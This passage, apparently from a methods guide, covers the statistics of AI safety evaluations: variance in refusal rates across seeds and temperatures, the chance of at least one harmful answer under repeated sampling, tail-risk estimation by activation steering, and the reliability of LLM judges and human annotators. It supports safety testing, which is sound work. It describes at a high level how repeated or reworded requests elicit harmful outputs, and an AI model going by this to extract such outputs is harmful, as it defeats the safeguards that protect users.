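All these formulas assume independent prompts, so they don't suit sets built from templates or paraphrases. Miller's clustered standard error is the usual starting point for such sets. It adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the average score. If two prompts in a group both score above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the standard error grows.

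Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates with ten topics each, and that the 100 riskier prompts all come from the same ten templates. The standard error for the population then rises from 0.62 to 1.06 points. Ten responses per prompt would reduce this only to 0.92 points, because there are still only 100 independent templates. The effect can also be small, as on one of Miller's reading tests, where grouping raised the standard error by only 10%.

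Hazard categories need different treatment if the evaluator chose them deliberately. A test that always covers the same ten hazards does not sample them, so differences between hazards add no sampling error to the overall rate. They add error only if the ten are meant to represent a wider range of hazards, in which case ten is a very small sample.

The clustered formula becomes unreliable with few groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated grouped questions and found that the formula's intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples. A Bayesian interval worked, using a model in which each group had its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate.

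Paraphrases add a third layer, because a request's wording can matter as well as its content. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures sensitivity to wording and splits the variance into parts for the item, the wording and the run. It cannot separate the last two because it uses only one run per wording, so it treats its figure for wording as an upper bound.

### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds:

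| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Across all 20 settings, between 18% and 28% of requests changed label, depending on the model. Part of this variation comes from the middle category, partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as unsafe lowered the average from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting it as safe lowered it to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

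Percentages of prompts with mixed verdicts do not belong in an uncertainty budget, because they grow with the number of runs. In the running example, about 13% of prompts would get mixed verdicts in five runs and 26% in 20, although the flagged rate stays at 4.0%. Flips in opposite directions also partly cancel when verdicts are averaged into a rate.

Larsen treats the most common label for each request as the correct one. By that standard, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B was wrong for 7.5% of requests, and Larsen recommends at least three samples per request. This is good advice for classifying individual requests, but one response per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate of a rate, and taking a majority vote changes the measurand. If the evaluator in the running example kept only the majority verdict from five responses, the flagged rate would fall from 4.0% to 1.8%, because most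 of the riskier prompts would count as safe.

Lowering the temperature reduces flips between runs, but it may not make the rate more precise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes the within-prompt variance but triples the between-prompt variance, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

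### Variation at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, when a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one), responses vary because of rounding. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises, explains that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. That order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then diverges. Software that fixes the order of additions removes much of this variation on a given type of hardware, but evaluators who use a provider's service usually can't choose the software.

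*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities directly and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The most affected responses are therefore probably those where the model gives substantial probability to more than one token. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports standard deviations in accuracy of 0.2 to 1.6 points for four models using a common 16-bit number format.

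The effect on refusals is similar in size. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent encoded requests to four small models at temperature zero. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical from run to run, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed. These changes nearly cancelled out, so when the researchers repeated nine conditions with 100 harmful requests each, the refusal rate moved by no more than 2 points.

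Such figures can be converted into a standard error. Two responses to the same prompt get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average disagreement between two runs is 2W. If 4.3% is the disagreement between two runs, W is 0.0215 and the fixed-set standard error for 1,000 prompts is 0.46 points. This is close to the 0.55 points in the running example, so setting the temperature to zero doesn't justify omitting run-to-run variation.

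Some of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen found that at temperature zero, all five responses were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of Llama's 643 sets of identical responses and 9 of Qwen's 154. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the mixed labels. In a test with one response and one verdict per prompt, the usual standard error also includes this noise from the judge.

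### Intervals for small samples

Even a large safety test can have small parts, such as 50 prompts about one hazard. If the judge flags one of the 50 responses, the common methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval for 1 flag in 50 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.5% to 10.4% |

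The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage. The Bayesian interval takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + y and 1 + n − y, where y is the number of flags among n responses. Bowyer and colleagues tested all four methods on simulated data with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had nearly correct coverage, and Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary.

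The usual interval does much worse at the low rates typical of safety tests. With 100 prompts and a true flagged rate of 1%, the judge flags nothing in 37% of tests, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. Its coverage is only about 63%. (A judge that misses most harm can also produce a zero, and none of these intervals allows for that.)

The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian formulas in the table all assume independent verdicts, so entering 500 responses to the same 50 prompts makes the intervals too narrow. Resampling prompts accounts for repeated responses, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these bootstrap intervals are also too narrow in small samples. A Bayesian model with a separate rate for each prompt is safer.

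### The chance of at least one unsafe answer

Someone who can ask repeatedly needs only one harmful answer. If the tries are independent and each produces a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of at least one in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In the running example, ten responses per prompt would produce at least one flag on 18% of prompts, and 100 responses would do so on 67%, while the average flagged rate stays at 4.0%. Using 4.0% as p for every prompt would give 34% and 98%, which are too high because the flags are concentrated on a minority of prompts. Calculating the risk over repeated tries from an average rate therefore requires knowing how p varies between prompts.

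*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that testing with three or fewer samples per prompt underestimates the risk of failure. This is true of the chance of at least one failure, but the estimate of the average failure rate is unbiased even with one sample per prompt, provided it is drawn at the temperature used in deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports uniformly strong safety scores from a shallow test at temperature zero, although repeated sampling had already produced failures.

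The largest of these experiments is by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five models, first once at temperature zero and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. The table shows the share of requests with at least one response that the judge scored as harmful:

| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
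|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a model that never answered harmfully would get at least one flag on 63% of requests. The judge was a version of StrongREJECT, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* people rejected nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT flags they checked, though mostly on responses to altered requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters. With one response to each of 50 unaltered requests, three judges all gave Llama 2 7B a success rate of zero. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% according to a judge that looks for stock refusal phrases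 and 50% according to a language model with a detailed rubric.

Measuring very small probabilities by sampling also takes many samples. For a probability of one in 10,000, a relative standard uncertainty of 20% requires about 250,000. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This weighting corrects for the alteration on average, so the estimate is unbiased. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, but it requires access to the model's weights, and any error by the judge carries over into the estimate.

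Because the estimates took less computation, the researchers could also test the effect of wording. They asked another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, keeping roughly the same meaning and without trying to trick the tested models. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Testing a single wording, even many times, therefore gives weak evidence about how a model responds to the request.

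Evaluators can use extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, to extend such results to new prompts. If a share F of prompts has a risk below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, report that forecasts based on the largest observed risks worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted results for 70% of their rewordings from the other 30%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both groups, and predicting results for new requests would be a harder test.

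### Errors that every run shares

Repeated runs measure only the variation between runs, so, like extra prompts, they can't reduce a judge's bias. Rescoring identical text, as Larsen did, can detect an inconsistent judge, but not one that misses the same harmful response every time.

Repeated runs also cannot measure the effect of test conditions that stay the same throughout. Zhou and colleagues submitted the five runs of each problem in a single batch, and they note that their checks could not detect drift in the provider's service or an influence common to all five. An evaluator who completes every run in one afternoon cannot tell how results would differ with next month's version of the service. If every run uses the same system prompt, judge and rubric, the evaluator cannot estimate the effect of changing any of them, and so has to vary them deliberately.

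## Crossed experiments on judges and rubric wording

Researchers run crossed experiments to find out how much a rate depends on the judge or the rubric. Every judge scores every response under every version of the rubric. This shows whether a judge is strict under one wording and lenient under another, which researchers would miss if they measured the two effects separately.

Suppose two judges each flag 40 of the 1,000 responses in the running example, but only 25 of their flags fall on the same responses. Their flagged rates are identical, yet they disagree about 30 responses. Statisticians call this an interaction between item and judge, and a difference in overall strictness a main effect of the judge. Interactions partly cancel in a rate. If each of the 30 disputed responses is equally likely to be flagged by either judge, the gap between the two rates has a standard deviation of √30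 responses, or 0.55 percentage points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce that to 0.17 points but wouldn't shrink a main effect.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists face the same problem with exams, where a candidate's mark depends on the questions and the examiner. They handle it with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The researcher first collects crossed data and estimates how much variance each factor and interaction adds to a single score. The researcher then projects the error of any proposed design by dividing each of these variance components by the number of levels the design averages over. The formula (B + W/R)/n for repeated runs is a simple case, with prompts as the only factor.

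Messing applied the theory to judges in April 2026, in a framework called Total Evaluation Error. The model for a single verdict is:

verdict = overall mean + item + wording + temperature + judge + item×wording + item×temperature + wording×temperature + item×judge + wording×judge + residual

An item is a prompt and one existing response from a system under test. "Wording" refers to the judge's instructions, and "temperature" refers to the judge's temperature setting. Because the responses are fixed, the experiment can't measure decoding noise in the system under test.

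For N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats at one temperature, the variance of the average verdict is:

[σ²(item) + σ²(item×temperature)]/N + [σ²(wording) + σ²(wording×temperature)]/V + σ²(item×wording)/(NV) + σ²(item×judge)/(NM) + σ²(wording×judge)/(VM) + σ²(residual)/(NVMR)

Messing treats items and wordings as random draws from larger populations, but judges and temperatures as deliberate choices, so the formula has no term for the judge's main effect.

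### The safety experiment

The items came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four systems answered 36 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, which gave 141 items after Messing dropped three. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored every item eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 verdicts. The overall safe rate was 94.2%.

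| Component | Share of one verdict's variance | Divisor | Contribution to the average's variance (points²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 22.1% | 141 | 0.86 |
| Item × judge | 44.2% | 141 × 3 | 0.57 |
| Item × wording | 4.0% | 141 × 5 | 0.03 |
| Residual | 28.5% | 141 × 5 × 3 × 8 | 0.01 |
| Other, taken as wording × judge | 1.2% | 5 × 3 | 0.44 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.90 |

The shares come from Messing. The last column is the result of applying the projection formula to them, with 0.942 × 0.058 as the variance of one verdict. The total corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points, the same figure Messing reports.

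Disagreement between judges about particular items is the largest part of a single verdict's variance, but it contributes only 30% of the average's variance because it averages over 423 pairs of item and judge. The combination of wording and judge is about 1% of a single verdict's variance but contributes 23% of the average's, because there are only 15 combinations. It implies that rewording the instructions moves one judge's overall rate by about 2.5 points (one standard deviation). The usual standard error in the running example is 0.62 points, and it includes none of this. (An evaluator who calibrates one judge and one wording against human labels may not need a separate row for it.)

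Messing projects that doubling the items would reduce the variance by 38.7%, using one judge instead of three would increase it by 106%, and adding five repeats would reduce it by less than 0.1%. By the formula, doubling the judges to six would reduce it by about 27%, so doubling the items looks more effective.

That ranking depends on leaving out the judge's main effect. Another version of Messing's paper includes it, divided by the number of judges, and there it makes up 43.8% of the average's variance, bringing the total for all terms involving judges to 73%. (The similarity to the 44.2% in the table is a coincidence.) The standard uncertainty is then about 1.8 points, and doubling the number of judges reduces the variance by 37%, compared with 22% for doubling the number of items. The April formula suits a rate defined by these three judges. An evaluator who wants a rate that holds for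 other, similar judges needs the larger uncertainty and should add judges first.

In the same version, the projected standard error with three judges and three wordings is 49% lower than with one of each, but this design would need nine times as many judge calls. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would need 120 times as many calls as the basic design and reduce the standard error by only about 5% more.

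### How far the figures can be trusted

The variance shares come from a linear model of probabilities, which is a rough approximation when 94% of verdicts are the same. In a logit model, which works in log-odds, item-by-judge disagreement rises from 44% to 87% of the variance. The residual variance is fixed at π²/3, or 3.29, and made up only 1.8% of the total. The item-by-judge effect must therefore have a standard deviation of nearly 13 units of log-odds, when a shift of 5 units is enough to turn a 50% chance into 99.3%. An estimate that extreme usually means that each judge gives almost the same verdict on an item every time, so the data cannot show how large the effect is. The logit result therefore supports the ranking of the components but not the 87% figure. Messing also warns against applying the percentages to tests with different safe rates.

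The experiment used only three judges, and by the GUM's approximation, a standard deviation estimated from three values has a relative uncertainty of 50%. When Messing removed each judge in turn, the combined share of the judge terms ranged from 68% to 83%, so no single judge accounts for the result.

The disagreement might instead come from mixing strong and weak judges. To check, Messing had three groups of three judges score the same 24 items. Item-by-judge disagreement accounted for 23.8% of the variance in the original group, 28.3% among open-weight models and 60.6% among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that the disagreement is genuine, since it was largest among the most capable judges. But the original group's share was 44% on 141 items and 24% on these 24, so the figure depends heavily on a few contested items.

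The 141 items also aren't independent, because up to four of them share each prompt. If the responses to a prompt were always equally harmful, the item component would be averaged over 36 values instead of 141, and the standard uncertainty would rise from 1.4 to 2.1 points. The average also mixes four systems, so it isn't the safe rate of any one of them.

Messing's coverage figures need similar caution. The design has 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature. For each one, Messing calculated both the usual and the full interval and checked whether they contained the average over all 45. The usual interval did so for 36 combinations (80%) and the full interval for 42 (93%). All 45 share the same items and three judges, so they are far from independent trials. The result shows that the usual interval is too narrow to account for the choice of judge and wording, but it doesn't establish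 that the full interval would have 93% coverage in a new test.

Few evaluators will collect 50,000 verdicts. Messing recommends a pilot with about 30 items, three wordings, five repeats and at least two judges. In a separate experiment on political ideology, a 30-item subset predicted the variance of the full design to within 6% when judges compared two responses, but underestimated it by 26% when they rated single responses from 1 to 5. Both subsets correctly showed which source of variance was largest.

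The audits above found that a judge's error rates can differ from one system under test to another. Messing's model can't represent this because it has no interaction between judge and system.

### Equivalent rubrics and stricter rubrics

A language model wrote Messing's alternative wordings, and such paraphrases may vary less than instructions written by different people. They could also differ slightly in meaning, in which case a changed verdict would be correct. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, guarded against differences in meaning by requiring three annotators to agree that each rewrite kept the same prohibitions, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and threshold for harm.

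The judges read records of AI agents' actions, together with a written safety policy, and labelled each record safe or unsafe. The certified rewrites changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the start. Weng and colleagues also ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero and measured how often two runs disagreed. They call this rate jitter and subtract it from the share of verdicts that changed under a rewrite to get the excess flips.

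Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. All figures are percentages of verdicts:

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, new sentence structure | Excess flips, synonyms | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
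| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The excess averaged 3.5% to 7.6% across the three kinds of rewrite for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, and was statistically significant for each. For GPT-5.4-mini it averaged 1.1% and was not significant. Without the correction for jitter, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked almost twice as unstable as Claude Haiku, with 7.9% of verdicts changing compared with 4.3%. Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the largest excess, but their results include 10.4% for Gemini.

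After subtracting jitter, the lenient policy changed roughly 5 to 50 times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, depending on the judge. Almost all of the lenient policy's changes were from unsafe to safe, as they should be. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

A stricter policy defines a different measurand, so the change from 32% to 71% of verdicts is not a measurement error. An uncertainty budget should therefore name the exact policy and include only the effect of rewording it. These percentages would also be lower in an ordinary test, because half of the records that Weng and colleagues drew from their main dataset were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the whole dataset. A record was ambiguous if people labeled it differently under strict and lenient standards.

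Weng and colleagues added GPT-5.6-sol to see whether a more capable judge would do better, since the other four are small, cheap models. It had no excess flips, which suggests that rewording matters less for stronger judges, though one judge can't establish this. They still class it as "fragile" because 31% of its flips were on unambiguous records under equivalent rewrites, but that percentage does not subtract jitter. If a judge changes its verdict no more often under a rewrite than under an identical prompt, its flips are evidence of randomness rather than sensitivity to wording.

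The classification comes from a Policy Invariance Score, which combines excess flips, the direction of the strict-to-lenient flips and the share of flips on unambiguous records. The researchers chose the scaling so that the worst judge they observed would score about 0.03, so the score has no independent meaning. Their proposed Judge Card is more useful because it lists the three components separately, along with the temperature, the output format, the number of reruns, the model version and the date. It should describe the policy in use, because GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips of the four small judges under one policy and the most under another.

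### From flips to rates

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a larger experiment outside safety, also found that rewording changes judges' verdicts. It tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge scored each item under two wordings of the same instruction, and repeated each prompt so that the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurs without rewording. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence, 5.7 for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage.

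Seven of the 25 judges came from one developer, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treated judges from the same developer as a cluster. After this adjustment, only the effects for coherence and fact-checking clearly exceeded two points, the smallest difference they considered practically important. Much of the coherence effect came from its five-point scale, and merging the ratings into high and low reduced the effect to 7.4 points. The yes-or-no fact-checking question most closely resembles a safety verdict. The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark because the correct answer always came first in paired comparisons. No independent reviewer has checked that the paired instructions in the current version mean the same thing.

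They also found that a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. They therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

Neither study's figures can be used directly in a budget for a safety rate. If a judge flags a response with probability p under one wording and q under another, the excess flip rate is the average of (p − q)² over all responses, while the change in the flagged rate is the average of p − q. Positive and negative differences can cancel in the second average but not in the first. Suppose rewording causes 36 excess flips among the 1,000 responses in the running example, and the judge always gives the same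 verdict when the wording is unchanged. If all 36 go from safe to unsafe, the flagged rate rises from 4.0% to 7.6%. If 18 go each way, the rate stays at 4.0%. An evaluator should therefore calculate the flagged rate separately under each wording and use the spread of those rates in the budget.

Even irrelevant edits can shift verdicts in a consistent direction. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe.

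### What a panel of judges is worth

Averaging over several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If M judges have errors of equal variance, and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M times the variance for one judge. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

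effective number of judges = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective number of judges is 1.5. The panel reduces the standard deviation of the error by 18% relative to a single judge, compared with 42% for three independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine judge models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about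 0.02%.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and the best judge beat the panel on two related datasets. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli deliberately included many items that people dispute, which lowers accuracy, but the effective number of judges was still 2.0 on a preference test with fixed answers. None of the tasks concerned safety.

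Judge models from different developers still make correlated errors. In Kohli's data, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, although the panel outperformed every individual judge. Evaluators should therefore measure the correlation on their own task.

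The closest evidence to a safety test comes from web-browsing agents. Ameur and colleagues report a dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 among three judges of these agents, even when comparing runs with the same true outcome and similar length. The figures come from an earlier analysis that they did not rerun, and two of the judges used the same underlying model.

The effective number describes only scatter. Suppose three judges all have the error rates of the judge in the first version of the running example, which wrongly flagged 20 of 975 safe responses and overstated the unsafe rate by 1.5 points. The average of their unsafe rates is also 1.5 points too high, whether or not their errors are correlated.

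A majority vote can remove false alarms, but only if the judges raise them on different responses. If the judges' errors were independent, at least two judges would falsely flag about one of the 975 safe responses. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, that number would rise to about 17 under a beta-binomial model, a common way to represent correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

### Agreement without a reference

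Under strong assumptions, the pattern of agreement among three judges is enough to estimate an unsafe rate without human labels. The seven unknowns are the unsafe rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The verdicts provide seven statistics: three flagged rates, three pairwise covariances and one measure of how all three judges' verdicts vary together. If every judge is better than chance and their errors are independent given the true label, these statistics determine all seven unknowns.

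This method fails when judges' errors are correlated, because it counts shared mistakes as evidence about the true labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, its average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the dependence between judges grew to 0.23, which is well below the levels they report for real judges. Labelling a random 10% of the responses kept the error between 0.6 and 1.0 points. They recommend random human audits as the default, with the panel as a sensitivity analysis.

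Crossed experiments also can't establish whether judges are accurate, because Messing's variance components describe only how verdicts differ from one another. Any error that all the judges share goes into the overall mean. If three judges flag 38, 40 and 42 of 1,000 responses, their rates have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but all three are at least 1.3 points too high if the true rate is 2.5%. When judges disagree, the components don't show which one is accurate. The 60.6% item-by-judge share among the most capable judges would be the same whichever of the three was right.

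Disagreement helps show where human labels are most needed. In another of Messing's experiments, nine people labelled 50 responses about state institutions for propaganda, and three judges classified the same responses under 45 combinations of settings. The judges matched the human majority every time on the third of responses where the verdicts varied least, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. Labelling contested responses first would therefore find many of the judges' mistakes, but not all. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on 29 items, so an audit also needs a random sample of the responses on which every judge agrees.

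## Studies of disagreement among human annotators

The corrections and audits described so far treat human labels as the truth. In the running example, 25 of 1,000 responses count as unsafe because annotators labelled them unsafe, but other annotators might have labelled 20 or 40 that way. Any error in the labels carries over into the judge's measured error rates and the corrected unsafe rate.

### Why annotators disagree

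Suppose a response explains how lock-picking works and warns against breaking in, and one annotator labels it unsafe while another labels it safe. One of them may have made a mistake, such as skipping a paragraph. The rubric may be unclear, for instance if it bans "help with burglary" without saying whether general explanations count. Or both annotators may have read everything carefully and disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

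A slip is a mistake about a response that has a correct label. Slips bias the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity, so the evaluator should find and fix them. If the rubric is unclear, the response has no correct label yet and the measurand is undefined, so the evaluator has to finish defining it. If annotators really differ in judgement, there is nothing to fix, and the evaluator can report the distribution of labels or give separate rates for different standards.

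One round of labelling can't separate the causes of annotator disagreement. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, notes that if each annotator scores a response once, the spread of scores mixes each person's own inconsistency with differences between people. Having the same annotators relabel some responses later gives an estimate of their inconsistency. If disagreement falls after the evaluator clarifies the rubric, the unclear rubric was causing some of it. Any disagreement left after accounting for both is probably a difference of judgement.

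### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to achieve when harm is rare, because two people who label almost everything safe will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

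α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha can handle missing labels and any number of annotators. On a graded scale, it can also treat a small disagreement as less serious than a large one.

Here are two illustrative sets of 1,000 responses, each labelled by annotators A and B:

| | Both say unsafe | Only A | Only B | Both say safe | Agreement | κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
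| Harm is rare | 5 | 20 | 20 | 955 | 96% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Half are unsafe | 480 | 20 | 20 | 480 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Because harm is rare, annotators A and B would agree on 95.1% of responses by chance, so 96% agreement is barely an improvement. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because B agrees with A on only 5 of the 25 responses that A considers unsafe.

Kappa also depends on how common unsafe responses are, even if the annotators' error rates on safe and unsafe responses stay the same. Suppose two annotators independently catch 90% of unsafe responses and mislabel 1% of safe ones. If 2.5% of responses are unsafe, the annotators agree on 97.6% of all responses and kappa is 0.62. If half are unsafe, they agree on 90.0%, but kappa rises to 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different unsafe rates are therefore not comparable.

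An uncertainty budget needs the unsafe rate that each annotator's labels imply, so none of these statistics can serve as a row in it. In the first row of the table, both annotators have an unsafe rate of 2.5%, so replacing one with the other would not change the rate, despite a kappa of 0.18. If three annotators' rates on the same responses are 2.0%, 2.5% and 4.0%, their standard deviation is 1.04 points. Dividing by √3 gives an uncertainty of 0.60 points from the choice of annotators, about as much as the 0.62 points from sampling 1,000 responses.

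### How slips distort a judge's calibration

In the first version of the running example, 25 of 1,000 responses are truly unsafe and the judge flags 20 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. If annotators wrongly label 1% of the 975 safe responses as unsafe, they add an average of 9.75 responses to the group labelled unsafe, for a total of 34.75. The judge correctly passes nearly all of these added responses, but each pass counts as a miss, so its estimated sensitivity falls to 20.2/34.75, or 58%.

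In general, if annotators mislabel a share e of safe responses, independently of the judge's verdicts, then:

estimated sensitivity = [θS + (1 − θ)eF] / [θ + (1 − θ)e]

As before, θ is the true unsafe rate, S the judge's sensitivity and F its false positive rate. With e = 1%, S = 80% and F = 2.1%:

| True unsafe rate | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 79% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 58% |
| 0.5% | 28% |

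The estimated false positive rate hardly changes, because about 10 responses are a tiny part of the safe group. But Youden's J, which the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by, falls from 0.78 to 0.56. A flagged rate of 4.0% therefore gives a corrected unsafe rate of 3.5% instead of 2.5%. A direct human count of the same responses would also give 3.5%. Labelling more responses would not remove this error, because slips of this kind all shift the rate in the same direction.

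Annotators' slips can also make a judge look better than it is. If alarming words mislead both the annotators and the judge, the annotators will slip on responses that the judge wrongly flagged. Suppose they label 10 of the judge's 20 false alarms unsafe. The judge's estimated sensitivity then rises to 30/35, or 86%, and its false positive rate appears to halve, while the corrected rate is still 3.5%. Showing annotators the judge's verdict before they label could have the same effect.

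An error rate of 1% is not pessimistic for human annotators. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai et al., 2025) compared individual annotators' labels with the final labels on three sets of records of AI agents' actions. On average, a single annotator matched 94.3% to 99.3% of the final labels, depending on the set. Some mismatches may be differences of judgement rather than mistakes.

Rechecking the 35 or so responses labelled unsafe is enough to correct this kind of error, because every safe response mislabelled as unsafe is among them. Missed unsafe responses are harder to find because they are spread among more than 960 responses labelled safe, but they also affect the rate less. If annotators missed 10% of the unsafe responses, the measured unsafe rate would fall by only 0.25 percentage points.

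An enriched calibration set is less vulnerable to labeling errors than a random sample. In a set of 200 unsafe and 400 safe responses, mislabeling 1% of the safe responses adds four to the unsafe group and lowers the classifier's estimated sensitivity from 85% to 83%. Random samples are better for most other purposes, but their unsafe labels need more careful checking.

### Strict and lenient labels for the same records

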